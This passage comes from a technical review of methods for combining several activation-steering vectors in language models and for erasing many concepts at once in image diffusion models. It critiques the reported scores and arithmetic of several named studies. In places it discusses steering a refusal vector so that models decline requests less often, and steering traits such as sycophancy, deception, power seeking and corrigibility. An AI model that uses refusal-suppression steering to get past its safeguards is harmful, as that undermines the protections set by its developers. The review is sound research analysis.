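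The coherence scores suggest interaction more strongly. If an unsteered model scores close to 100 and each vector alone leaves coherence at 75 or more, two vectors whose effects simply add should leave it at 50 or more. Three Qwen results and one Llama result are below 50. This is only a rough check, because some of the single vectors, especially in Qwen, already produced incoherent text.

Subbiah and colleagues tested combinations of more styles on a different task, in which the models wrote emails and summaries. A judge rated each style from −2 to 2. Scores fell under every method as the number of styles grew, and most methods scored zero or below with four styles. Only the unit-norm method kept producing coherent text. The unit-norm method at layer 20 gave the best balance for Qwen, and the tuned mean gave the best balance for Llama.

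The change of task makes the result with four styles look somewhat worse than it otherwise would, because many of the vectors had already lost much of their effect when the researchers moved them from short questions to emails and summaries. This lowers the starting point, but it doesn't explain why scores kept falling as they added more styles.

### Language, length and refusal

Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026. They tested four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and three attributes: the language of the answer, its conciseness, and refusal, which they steered to make the model less likely to decline a request. They chose each vector's layer and strength by testing that vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

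Their score was the harmonic mean of the results for each attribute and a judge's rating of relevance and coherence. The baseline was the same model given written instructions, such as a request to answer briefly in German.

Combining the language and refusal vectors beat prompting on average in all four models. Combining the language and conciseness vectors generally scored below prompting, and the results varied more between languages. Combining all three vectors beat prompting in every model, but the results varied more between languages than with either pair.

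Kang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the angles between the vectors, but the prompting baseline could also explain it. They mention that prompted models frequently refused. This isn't surprising, since developers train chat models to refuse certain requests even when the user insists. Refusals would lower the prompting score in exactly the two combinations that include the refusal attribute, which are also the two where steering outperformed prompting. Testing refusal with conciseness, without a change of language, could have helped separate the explanations, but they didn't try this pair.

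The three-vector result also weakens the case for using separate layers. The refusal and conciseness vectors shared a layer in all four models, so the method added their sum there, and the combination still beat prompting.

A high score doesn't guarantee good text. One of the paper's examples of successful steering is a German answer about vaccines that includes the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" (no infection: no illness, no pain), where both uses of "Kein" should be "Keine".

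### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Kang and colleagues suggest that earlier failures came from poorly chosen layers and strengths. Layer choice probably isn't the main reason for their disagreement with Subbiah and colleagues, who also tried placing each vector at its own best layer. That method lowered the trait score by 26.6 points in Qwen and 18.9 in Llama, and coherence fell below 50 in both. But Subbiah and colleagues' layers were at most four apart, while the language vector in Kang and colleagues' smallest model was eight layers from the others, so a wider gap might have helped.

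The choice of attributes seems more important. Language, length and willingness to answer are fairly separate decisions, and a short answer in German is ordinary text. Writing styles all affect word choice, so each one limits how the others can be expressed, and a summary that combines rhyme, slang and a screenplay format is unusual. Some of the 36 styles were also hard to produce even with one vector, whereas all three of Kang and colleagues' attributes worked well alone at the right settings.

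The baselines differ even more. Subbiah and colleagues compare each vector's effect in combination with its effect alone, while Kang and colleagues compare the combination with an instruction. Both can be right about the same system. Suppose two vectors each score 75 alone and 55 together, while prompting scores 50. Combining them loses 20 points relative to using each alone but still beats prompting by 5.

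In an appendix, Kang and colleagues compare combinations of vectors with language steering alone. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector lowered the overall score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers. They treat this as preliminary support for their view that orthogonal vectors combine better. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because only the combined score includes success on the refusal attribute.

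The two studies' results differ less for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that appears in both. Of Kang and colleagues' four models, it had the weakest results when language was combined with conciseness, and the widest spread between languages when language was combined with refusal. Larger models may combine vectors better, but four models from two families are too few to establish that.

Most of the disagreement is probably due to the baseline, and much of the rest to the choice of attributes. Kang and colleagues' results show that a few well-separated attributes can produce usable combinations, but not that the effects are additive.

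### Is the loss really an interaction?

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report all four measurements needed to calculate an interaction term. To make a model warm towards users without making it sycophantic, they subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector. The additive prediction and interaction term below are calculated from their scores.

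| Score | Neither | Sycophancy vector subtracted | Warmth vector added | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 45.5 | +6.0 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | −1.0 |

The combination leaves the model much colder than it was before steering, but the warmth score is within a point of the additive prediction. Subtracting the sycophancy vector by itself lowers warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector adds only 4.5. Ogasawara and colleagues describe the loss as interference between the two traits, but it is a side effect of one vector, and a developer could have predicted it by testing each vector separately. The interaction term for sycophancy is larger, at 6 points, but it combines four measurements and could be mostly noise.

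For other pairs of traits, they measured how much control one vector keeps when another is also active. They moved the strength of the first vector from −1 to 1 and recorded the range of the resulting scores, which reflect how strongly the model prefers the answer that matches the trait. For wealth seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the ranges were:

| Other trait | Cosine with wealth seeking | Range with other vector subtracted | Range with other vector added |
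|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 1.93 | 1.20 |

Control over wealth seeking is generally weaker when the other vector overlaps with it more. Corrigibility shows the same pattern, with ranges of about 2.5 to 3.3 when paired with the two traits it overlaps with most and about 5 when paired with wealth seeking. These comparisons are better evidence that the cosine matters than Kang and colleagues' three attributes, because they test the same trait with several partners. But they cover only five traits and only multiple-choice questions.

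Some of the lost control probably comes from the combined strength of the vectors. Ogasawara and colleagues scaled each vector so that the range in which it worked well alone ran from −1 to 1. Adding a second vector that points in nearly the same direction pushes the activation past that range, and the response flattens or reverses. Adding one that points in nearly the opposite direction cancels much of the first. Lower strengths might fix the overshoot, but they would make the cancellation worse.

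The sum may also be the wrong vector to begin with. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied eight personality tendencies from Jungian psychology, such as exploring possibilities and checking logical consistency. For twelve pairs of tendencies, they took the difference in average activations between fictional characters with high and low combined scores on both. The best weighted sum of the two tendencies' separate vectors came closer to this joint direction than sums of unrelated vectors did, but it left a substantial part of it unexplained.

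That remainder could be specific to the combination, in which case no sum of the separate vectors would contain it. It could also be noise, since each group had only ten characters and averages over so few examples can differ by chance. Zai and colleagues leave open whether the sum and the joint direction would change the model's behaviour differently.

### Collapse when vectors act at many layers

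The most severe failure is in *GEMS*, where Deng (2026) added three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, at each of twelve consecutive layers in the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 15 without steering, 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and more than 80,000 at 0.3. In a separate test on 50 school-level maths problems, the unsteered model solved 46 and the model with all three vectors solved 2.

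Deng attributes the collapse to two independent causes. The first is that the additions accumulate and make the activations too long. At a strength of 0.5, the activation's length rose from 1.09 times normal at layer 9, where steering began, to 3.4 times at layer 18, then fell back to 1.09 times by the last layer. The probability of the model's most likely next token also dropped from 43% to 11%.

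The injected vectors can account for only part of this extra length. Deng defines each vector as having a length of one. At a strength of 0.5 and with cosines near 0.8, the sum of the three has a length of about 1.4, so adding them at twelve layers could lengthen the activation by at most 17. By layer 20, the activation's length had risen from a normal 20 to 68, an increase of 48. If Deng added the vectors as defined, most of the increase must have come from the model's own layers processing activations they don't normally receive.

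The other proposed cause is interference between directions. Deng measured the cosine between the final activation and each steering direction. It was 0.64 to 0.66 when the corresponding vector acted alone, but 0.38 to 0.43 when all three acted together. Deng argues that because the vectors overlap heavily, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between them, adding them reinforces what they share and suppresses what is distinctive about each.

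Overlap alone can't explain this drop. If three unit vectors have a cosine of 0.8 between each pair, their sum has length √(3 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.79, and its dot product with each vector is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The cosine between the sum and each vector is therefore 2.6/2.79 = 0.93, so the sum stays closely aligned with all three.

Under simple addition, the alignment should rise. If the original activation is orthogonal to all three vectors and one vector alone gives a cosine of 0.65, the three together should give about 0.86, because their sum moves the activation 2.6 times as far along each direction as one vector does. The measured value is about 0.40, less than half of that.

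More likely, the combined push was so strong that the later layers stopped passing it on normally. Deng took these measurements at a strength of 0.5, where perplexity exceeded 120,000 and the model had already collapsed. The activation also passes through eleven more layers between the last injection and the final measurement. Its return to nearly normal length suggests that those layers changed it considerably. However, normal activations grow with depth, so extra length at layer 20 would matter less by the end even without such changes.

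A fairer control would be a single vector at a strength of about 1.4, which changes the activation by the same total amount as the three vectors at 0.5. If that also caused a collapse, the problem would be the size of the total change rather than the number of vectors. Deng gives neither the activation length nor the perplexity for a single vector, so the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

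The heavy overlap may come partly from how Deng built the vectors. Each is the difference between the activations for one short statement and those for a neutral prompt, which is the same for all three. The statements are similarly emphatic, calling for "absolute humility" or "brutal restraint", so the vectors probably share much of that style. Vectors averaged over many varied examples might overlap less.

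### Adding traits and suppressing them

Most of these experiments induce traits, whereas a blocklist has to suppress behaviours, and the side effects may differ. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared amplifying and suppressing traits in Qwen2.5-7B, using one vector at a time. Strong steering reduced coherence in both cases, but coherence began to fall at lower strengths, and fell more steeply, when the vector amplified a trait. This may be because suppressing an unusual trait moves the model towards its ordinary behaviour, while amplifying the trait moves it away. Experiments that induce several traits may therefore overstate the side effects of suppressing several.

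Van der Weij and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests by subtracting their five vectors as well as adding them. Subtracting a merged vector was no more reliable than adding one, and the weighted sum left the model more myopic than it was without steering. Subtracting the vectors at separate layers worked better, at least for myopia and wealth seeking. But the test used a single model from 2023 and questions with two possible answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would still write well with five or more behaviours suppressed.

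## Ways to combine steering vectors with less interference

Adding steering vectors together can fail because the vectors overlap, their sum is too long, or the sum changes tokens that needed no correction. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem, but most published methods combine several, so it is hard to tell which ones help.

### Removing the overlap

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation needs no training and very little compute. It works best when a developer wants more of two overlapping traits. If two vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.8, adding both at strength 1 moves the activation by 1.8 along each of them. Removing the overlap from the second vector before adding it reduces the movement to 1 along the first and 1.16 along the second, much closer to the intended 1.

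The results are worse when the developer wants one trait without the other. Suppose vectors for sycophancy and warmth have a cosine of 0.8, and the aim is to subtract the first and add the second:

| Procedure | Push along sycophancy | Push along warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Use both vectors unchanged | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Remove the overlap from the warmth vector | −1 | −0.44 |
| Remove the overlap from the sycophancy vector | +0.44 | +1 |

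With the original vectors, both pushes are weak but in the right direction. Orthogonalisation gives one trait its full push but moves the other in the wrong direction. To get a full push on both, the developer would have to multiply the difference between the vectors by five. The total change would then be 3.2 times as long as a single vector, which could make the text incoherent.

Ogasawara and colleagues recommend orthogonalising vectors before combining them, and use warmth and sycophancy as their motivating example. They acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate interference. The activations for these two traits separated poorly, which they attribute to training examples that showed both traits when each was meant to show only one. Better examples could fix that. But if warm answers tend to flatter the user, the overlap is part of what makes them warm, and removing it also removes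 some of the warmth.

Orthogonalising steering vectors doesn't keep the combined change small either, because perpendicular vectors at full strength add up to a longer vector than any one of them alone. This may partly explain Subbiah and colleagues' weak results with orthogonalised writing styles, where average coherence was only 37 in Qwen and 56 in Llama.

In Llama, the first style of each pair had an average trait score of 63.9, compared with 49.0 for the second, whose vector loses the overlap. Orthogonalisation probably didn't cause this gap, because averaging the tuned vectors instead produced an even larger one (61.9 and 42.8).

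### Rotating the activation

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, replaces several additions with one rotation. It works as follows:

1. For each trait, compute the usual steering vector and a second direction, which captures the main way that individual pairs of examples differ from the average.
2. Find a set of perpendicular directions that spans all of these. For k traits, this joint subspace has at most 2k dimensions.
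3. At each token, measure the activation's component along each trait vector. If the component is positive, set that trait's gate to zero. If it is negative, set the gate to the component's size.
4. Multiply each trait vector by its gate and add the results. The direction of this sum is the target.
5. Turn the part of the activation inside the joint subspace to point at the target, without changing its length. Leave the rest of the activation alone.

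For example, suppose two traits are perpendicular and we ignore the second direction for each. A token with components −3 and −4 has gates of 3 and 4, so the rotation changes its components to 3 and 4 and keeps its length at 5.

The gates are meant to preserve any trait a token already expresses, but the rotation may still change it. If a token has components −3 and 4 for two traits, only the first needs correcting. The published pseudocode would change the components to 5 and 0, which erases the second trait. The paper also mentions rotating within a single trait's plane, which would give 3 and 4 instead.

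Because rotation can't lengthen the activation, Ghasemi and colleagues can apply it before every attention and feed-forward computation instead of at one layer. They then usually add a small push, which they call a boost, towards the traits that need correcting.

They measure success partly by **geometric gain**, the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in the target traits, with a positive sign only if every trait improves. If two traits improve by 4 and 1 points, the gain is +2. If one improves by 4 and the other falls by 1, the gain is −2, even though the average trait score has risen. The measure penalises methods that strengthen one trait at the expense of another, but a tiny change in one score can flip its sign.

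These are the results for conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over every combination of the five tones:

| Tones at once | Unsteered score (0–10) | Score, addition | Score, ORBIT | Gain, addition | Gain, ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 | +2.52 | +2.76 |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 | +0.44 | +0.81 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

ORBIT is better in every row, but only modestly, and most of the gain disappears by three tones. With three tones, only 48% of the targeted tones improved in a typical answer (35% with addition), and the weakest tone fell by an average of 0.99 points under both methods. These measures contradict Ghasemi and colleagues' conclusion, based on the positive gains, that all the targeted traits improve together.

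The numbers are also hard to compare between rows because the unsteered score rises from 3.80 to 5.22 as more tones are tested. It should stay constant, since each tone appears equally often in every row and unsteered text doesn't depend on how many tones are tested. The score probably rises because the judge model rates all the target tones together and its ratings shift when there are more of them. The reported gains are also inexact. With a single tone, the gain should equal the rise in score, but ORBIT's reported gain is 2.76 and its score rises by 2.31.

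ORBIT did better with personality traits such as deception and empathy. Its gains in the same model were 4.36, 2.32 and 0.99 for one, two and three traits, compared with 2.30, 0.49 and 0.11 for addition. It can also suppress a trait. In one test, it raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 while lowering the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, although these two goals hardly conflict.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the boost rather than the rotation. In a test on pairs of personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 2.13 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the calibrated boost. The boost accounts for almost four-fifths of the increase, but it also brings back the usual trade-off with coherence. Doubling it raised the score to 4.12 and cut coherence from 82 to 57.

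The joint subspace helped some pairs more than others. When sycophancy was paired with empathy, simpler ways of combining rotations left sycophancy at about 2.0, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44 and empathy to 8.75. ORBIT had little advantage on the concise and expert tones, whose vectors really conflict. Its average score there was 7.03, compared with 6.91 for the best simple combination and 6.63 without steering.

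Ghasemi and colleagues also tested four and five tones in Llama-3.1-8B. ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five, compared with 4.64 and 4.58 for addition. With five tones, however, ORBIT's coherence was lower than addition's (81.6 compared with 87.2). They give no unsteered score for these tests. With three tones, the same model scored 5.16 without steering, so it is unclear whether either method still had a positive effect on the average tone.

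Steering mostly preserved the models' general abilities. On six short benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy mostly stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model's. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic problems stayed at 85% with one, two or three traits steered, and its largest drop on any benchmark was from 69% to 65%.

### Limiting the length and location of the change

Deng attributes the collapse of plain addition to both excess length and overlap, and designed GEMS to prevent both. At each of twelve layers, GEMS changes the output of the attention computation but not the feed-forward computation, which Deng describes as the pathway for factual knowledge. It makes the steering vectors perpendicular to one another and to the attention output, then mixes them with that output without changing its total length. The steering is strongest at layer 14 and gradually weakens in earlier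 and later layers.

Deng compared versions of GEMS on 50 school-level maths problems, using the same three vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism. The perplexity scores come from a separate test on ordinary text with the base version of the model:

| Version | Problems solved | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 (92%) | 14.82 |
| Full GEMS | 49 (98%) | 15.15 |
| Without orthogonalisation | 46 (92%) | 15.49 |
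| Without tapering between layers | 48 (96%) | 16.08 |
| Applied to the whole layer output | 2 (4%) | not reported |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) | 25,173 |

A sample of 50 problems is enough to show that plain addition broke the model, but too small to show that GEMS improved the model's maths or to rank the versions that solved between 46 and 49 problems. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, at roughly 81% to 97% for the unsteered model and 90% to nearly 100% for full GEMS.

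The three extra solutions may not reflect better reasoning either, because on those problems the unsteered model ran out of its 8,000-token allowance before giving a final answer. Otherwise, each version made one error, on the same problem. If steering had no effect on success, all three differences would favour the same version a quarter of the time by chance.

The experiment also leaves the cause of the collapse uncertain. Deng concludes that preserving length is essential, but no version removes only that constraint, since plain addition also drops orthogonalisation and tapering. Moving the intervention to the whole layer output changes the size of the intervention as well as its location, because GEMS turns its target by a fixed proportion, which changes a longer vector by more. The whole output is presumably much longer than one attention output because it is the running sum of many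 attention and feed-forward outputs.

GEMS may preserve the model's abilities partly because it makes only small changes to the attention output. With Deng's strengths of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, it rotates that output by at most about 9 degrees at any layer. Deng gives no trait scores, so the effect of GEMS can't be compared with that of the other methods.

There is some evidence that the combined steering had an effect. Deng identified words that each vector made more likely when used alone, then checked whether those words also became more likely when three vectors were active. They did on 70–88% of prompts for five of the six vectors tested, and on 58% for empathy, which could be chance. Random vectors averaged about 48%.

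Orthogonalising the vectors made the activations deviate less from normal, but this is largely what one would expect from adding a shorter combined vector. Deng's original vectors have cosines of about 0.8 with each other, so their sum is 1.5 times as long as the sum of the orthogonalised ones. Deviation measured by cosine grows roughly with the square of that length, so the original vectors should cause about 2.3 times as much deviation, which is almost exactly the difference Deng reports at layer 17.

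By the same calculation, orthogonalisation cuts the push along the original empathy vector by 44% and along the other two by about 31%. Whether this is good depends on what the vectors share. Without orthogonalisation, the model's writing drifted into jargon and philosophical prose, so at least some of what they share was probably unwanted.

### Learning when to steer

MAT-STEER, from Nguyen and colleagues, learns both the steering vectors and a gate for each one. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's activation, and the method changes the activation h to

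h + G₁(h)v₁ + G₂(h)v₂ + …

before restoring its original length. This resembles image methods that switch on erasure modules for each prompt, except that here the decision is made for each token. ORBIT calculates its gates directly from the trait vectors, whereas MAT-STEER has to train them.

The main training objective makes activations from bad answers resemble those from good answers. Three penalties discourage interference:

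- The first penalises gates that open on activations from good answers.
- A sparsity penalty keeps most gates closed even on bad answers, so that few vectors act on the same token.
- An orthogonality penalty discourages overlap between the vectors.

Nguyen and colleagues allow some overlap because related attributes may need it. In their best settings for question answering, the orthogonality penalty had a weight of 0.1, and the other two penalties had weights of 0.9.

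They trained Llama-3.1-8B on truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks:

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| LITO, a rival steering method | 58.6% | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| MAT-STEER | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

The truthfulness benchmark score fell by 2.3 points without the orthogonality penalty, 3.9 without the sparsity penalty and 4.6 without the penalty for changing good answers. Deciding when to steer therefore seems to have mattered more than separating the vectors. The gates also worked as intended on new text, with the toxicity gate averaging 0.61 on toxic samples and 0.08 on neutral ones, while the other gates stayed at 0.14 or below.

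These benchmarks test one attribute per question, so they don't show whether a single answer can express several traits. A second experiment comes closer to testing this, using five attributes of a good response, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A judge model preferred MAT-STEER to LITO in 56% of comparisons and to a simpler steering method in 72%. Its lead over the simpler method grew by 9 percentage points as the number of attributes rose from one to four, but MAT-STEER may also get worse as attributes are added, only more slowly.

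MAT-STEER did much worse in tests by Ghasemi and colleagues. With pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 1.51, barely above the unsteered 1.42, while ORBIT scored 3.08. MAT-STEER's coherence was higher, at 97.8 compared with 94.6 for ORBIT. In another test, MAT-STEER made answers slightly less helpful and less coherent than no steering. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that gates trained to correct bad answers may not be good at inducing an unusual personality.

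### Following a classifier

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which computes a steering direction for each activation instead of using one fixed vector for all of them. K-Steering trains a small neural network to recognise several traits from an activation. During generation, it calculates which small change to the activation would most raise the network's scores for the wanted traits and lower those for the unwanted ones, then moves the activation in that direction. One calculation covers all the traits, so there are no separate vectors to add.

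To remove traits, a variant of the method reverses the activation's component along the direction for the unwanted traits, whereas directional ablation only sets that component to zero.

In the blog post *Steering Language Models in Multiple Directions Simultaneously*, Luke Marks reported early results in which K-Steering looked much better than averaging the steering vectors. For the pairs of tones listed for Llama-3.2-3B, a separate classifier gave the target tones an average probability of 0.79 to 1 after K-Steering and 0.24 to 0.43 after steering with averaged vectors. For three tones, the ranges were 0.35 to 0.84 with K-Steering and 0.17 to 0.24 with averaged vectors. One of the target tones was sometimes almost absent, usually with averaged vectors but occasionally with K-Steering too.

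In the later paper, Oozeer and colleagues used a classifier at the model's final layer to compare methods. K-Steering scored highest for one, two and three traits in all three models, apart from one tie. These scores are weak evidence about the text itself, because K-Steering changes activations to get the desired output from one classifier, and a similar classifier may respond to the same changes even if a reader would notice little difference.

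A judge model then read the text in 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences between K-Steering and averaged vectors. Its choice of the better method matched the classifier's in 10 of them. Random guessing would do at least that well about 15% of the time, and these should have been the easiest cases to judge.

Ghasemi and colleagues found almost no benefit from K-Steering when a judge model scored the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the score for pairs of tones was 5.05, compared with 5.07 without steering, and coherence didn't change. The steering strength may have been too low. They searched strengths between 1 and 32, while Luke Marks reports that K-Steering could use about 50 in Llama-3.2-3B and as much as 500 in a smaller Qwen model. The right strength also depends on how the developer groups inputs into batches. Low strength is a weaker explanation for the results in Llama-3.2-3B,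 where K-Steering reduced coherence by about 7 points without improving the score for pairs of tones.

### Learning new input tokens

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) steers a model through its prompt instead of changing its activations midway through the model. The method learns an input embedding for each behaviour, which developers place in the prompt like an extra word. It then freezes these embeddings and trains one more token that means "and". Because the model processes the tokens as part of its input, its own layers can combine the behaviours, much as they do with written instructions.

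The paper reports better control than with written instructions or other steering methods, at similar response quality. Combining the tokens with instructions worked better still. The "and" token also generalised to behaviours and combinations it wasn't trained on, and for larger models, training on pairs was enough. The tests used behaviours that a program can check automatically, so it is less clear how well the method would work for traits such as warmth or honesty.

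### When the list of traits changes

Methods without training are easier to extend, but most still need some work for each new combination:

| Method | To add a new trait | To use a new combination |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised vectors | Compute one vector | Recompute the overlaps |
| ORBIT | Compute two directions | Rebuild the joint subspace and tune the boost |
| GEMS | Compute a vector for each layer | Choose the order and strengths |
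| MAT-STEER | Retrain the vectors and gates | No retraining within the trained set |
| K-Steering | Retrain the classifier | Tune the strength |
| Steering tokens | Train one token | No retraining, if the "and" token generalises |

Ghasemi and colleagues describe K-Steering and steering tokens as less flexible than this, saying that K-Steering needs retraining whenever the set of attributes changes and that steering tokens need training for each combination. But a K-Steering classifier trained on ten traits can steer towards any subset of them, and the steering-token paper reports success on combinations not seen in training.

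Retraining doesn't necessarily harm the existing traits much. When Nguyen and colleagues added a fourth question-answering task to MAT-STEER, average accuracy on the original three fell by 0.32 percentage points, compared with 1.12 for LITO and 2.74 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Tuning steering strengths could become a bigger obstacle than training. Oozeer and colleagues use a 12-step search to find the right strength for each combination of traits. That is manageable for the ten pairs of five tones, but 100 traits would require 59,400 steps for pairs alone. A developer could use one strength for all combinations, but this risks steering some too weakly and making the output of others incoherent.

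None of the experiments with ORBIT, GEMS, MAT-STEER or K-Steering combined more than five traits. With 100 traits, ORBIT's joint subspace could have up to 200 dimensions, and at each token the rotation would replace the activation's component in that subspace with a single direction. Preserving the activation's length wouldn't protect any other information stored in those dimensions.

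## Erasing up to a hundred concepts in one edit of an image model

Joint erasure targets every concept on a blocklist with a single change to the model's weights. The main methods that do this for up to 100 celebrities all edit the key or value matrices in cross-attention. They differ in how they keep the erasures from interfering with one another and with the concepts that should stay.

### The least-squares problem

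In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each of these matrices multiplies a text embedding of 768 numbers to produce a key or a value. For a given matrix W, the developer looks for a change Δ that would make each erased concept give the output its replacement concept gave before the edit, while each retained concept gives the same output as before.

Let the columns of E be the embeddings of the erase set, the columns of S the embeddings of the matching replacement concepts, and the columns of R the embeddings of the retain set. In this notation, the objective that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, take as their starting point is to minimise

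‖(W + Δ)E − WS‖² + ‖ΔR‖²

The first term is the erasure error, the total squared gap between what the erased concepts now produce and what their replacements used to produce. The second is the preservation error, the total squared change in the outputs of the retained concepts. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

(WE + ΔE − WS)Eᵀ + ΔRRᵀ = 0

and collecting the terms in Δ gives the solution

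Δ = W(S − E)Eᵀ(EEᵀ + RRᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The extra term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, ensures that the inverse exists and discourages large edits. In practice, developers give the two errors different weights. The calculation takes only seconds because it needs no images or training.

Because both errors depend on the same Δ, they compete whenever an erased and a retained embedding overlap. The table below shows the effect for one erased and one retained concept, with unit-length embeddings, equal weights and λ = 0.1. The last column gives the size of the smallest edit that would make both errors zero, relative to its size when the embeddings are orthogonal.

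| Cosine between the two embeddings | Erased output moves towards replacement | Retained output moves by | Edit needed to satisfy both exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% of the way | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 88.5% | 5.2% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 22.5% | 2.29 |

When a concept to be erased is similar to one to be preserved, the compromise erases the first incompletely and damages the second. An exact solution avoids both problems but requires a larger edit, which is more likely to damage concepts on neither list.

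This kind of least-squares edit leaves no preservation error if every retained embedding is orthogonal to every erased one, as in the first row of the table. Li and colleagues' proof that some error always remains therefore doesn't hold in general. But the embeddings of celebrity names are unlikely to be orthogonal, so preservation error is still a practical concern.

### How many constraints one matrix can meet

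Each row of Δ contains 768 numbers, and each listed embedding adds one linear equation for that row. One matrix can therefore meet at most 768 independent constraints exactly. Any embedding beyond 768 independent ones is a weighted sum of them, so its output must be the same weighted sum of their outputs. In two dimensions, for example, if an edit sends the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same output s, it must send (1, 1) to 2s, even if the developer wanted a different output.

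The standard celebrity test uses at most 100 names to erase and 100 to retain, well below this limit. If each name contributed one embedding and all 200 were linearly independent, some matrix would meet every constraint exactly. So the limit alone can't explain why a simple edit fails on 50 or 100 names.

One likely reason is that the names are similar to each other, so an exact solution would require a very large edit. Another is that a useful model has to preserve far more than 100 names. Lu and colleagues also protect the embeddings of ordinary COCO captions, and their derivation assumes that these embeddings span the whole embedding space. In that case, the only Δ that preserves all of their outputs exactly is zero. With a long enough retain set, the developer has to choose which errors to accept.

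### UCE: the plain solution

UCE, the method from Gandikota and colleagues' *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, applies the least-squares solution directly. Its only protection against interference is the retain set.

This works for a few concepts but often fails for many. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy on retained celebrities fell rapidly once UCE erased more than 10 people. With a retain set of 100, FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions also fell outside the range they consider reasonable.

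"MACE: Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models" reports similar damage when UCE erased 100 artistic styles. The FID on COCO captions rose from 14.04 to 77.72, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 19.17. The paper's own method, MACE, had an FID of 12.71 and a CLIP score of 29.51.

### MACE: separate adapters, then a merge

MACE splits the work into three stages so that each concept gets its own edit before anything is combined:

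1. **Clean the surrounding words.** A least-squares edit changes the words that appear alongside an erased name, so that they give the outputs they would give next to the replacement concept. It leaves the name itself alone.
2. **Train one adapter per concept.** Lu and colleagues generate eight images of each target and mark where the target appears. They then train a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible kind, for 50 steps to reduce the name's influence on those regions.
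3. **Merge the adapters.** Another least-squares calculation finds a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own concept's prompts while preserving the outputs for the retain set and for COCO captions.

The merge has the same form as UCE's objective, but the target output for each erased concept comes from the adapter trained on that concept instead of from a replacement phrase. The merge uses each adapter only on its own prompts, so an adapter doesn't need to work well on other adapters' concepts. But one matrix still has to fit all the target outputs, so fitting one more closely can worsen the fit to another.

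Lu and colleagues tested the stages separately on 100 celebrities:

| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Retained celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Stage 1 only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| Adapters averaged | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| Adapters merged by least squares | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full method | 4.31% | 84.56% |

Replacing the average with the least-squares merge nearly doubled accuracy on retained celebrities, but erased celebrities also appeared more often. The full method improved both figures by concentrating adapter training on the later part of image generation, when a face takes on a particular identity. Early on, the picture is an outline that could become anyone, so changes at that stage can affect every celebrity called Bill instead of only Bill Clinton. The training change accounts for 23 of the 52 percentage points that the full method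 gained over simple averaging on retained celebrities.

Although averaging the 100 adapters failed, it left almost no erased celebrity recognisable. This is odd because the adapters' weights sum to one in the published formula, so each should act at about a hundredth of its trained strength and erase too little. The adapters may have overlapped so much that their average suppressed famous faces in general. The code may also have combined them at a higher strength than the formula implies.

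Li and colleagues' tests of SPM, another method with one small adapter per concept, show how badly adapters can interfere without such a merge. SPM scales each adapter according to how closely the prompt matches its concept. After SPM erased 10 celebrities, the detector recognised 51.79% of the retained ones, but only 5.08% without the scaling. With 50 targets, both versions produced noise for any celebrity's name. The scaling did not keep the adapters from acting on other celebrities' names, but it did protect ordinary captions, where the CLIP score was 26.32 with scaling, 16.22 without it and 26.53 for the unedited model.

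### SPEED: editing where the retain set has no component

Li and colleagues' own method, SPEED, removes the competition between the two errors by restricting the edit. The null space of the retain set consists of all directions orthogonal to every retained embedding. If P is the projection onto that space, the method replaces Δ with ΔP. Since PR = 0, the retained outputs can't change, and the calculation only has to minimise the erasure error and the size of the edit:

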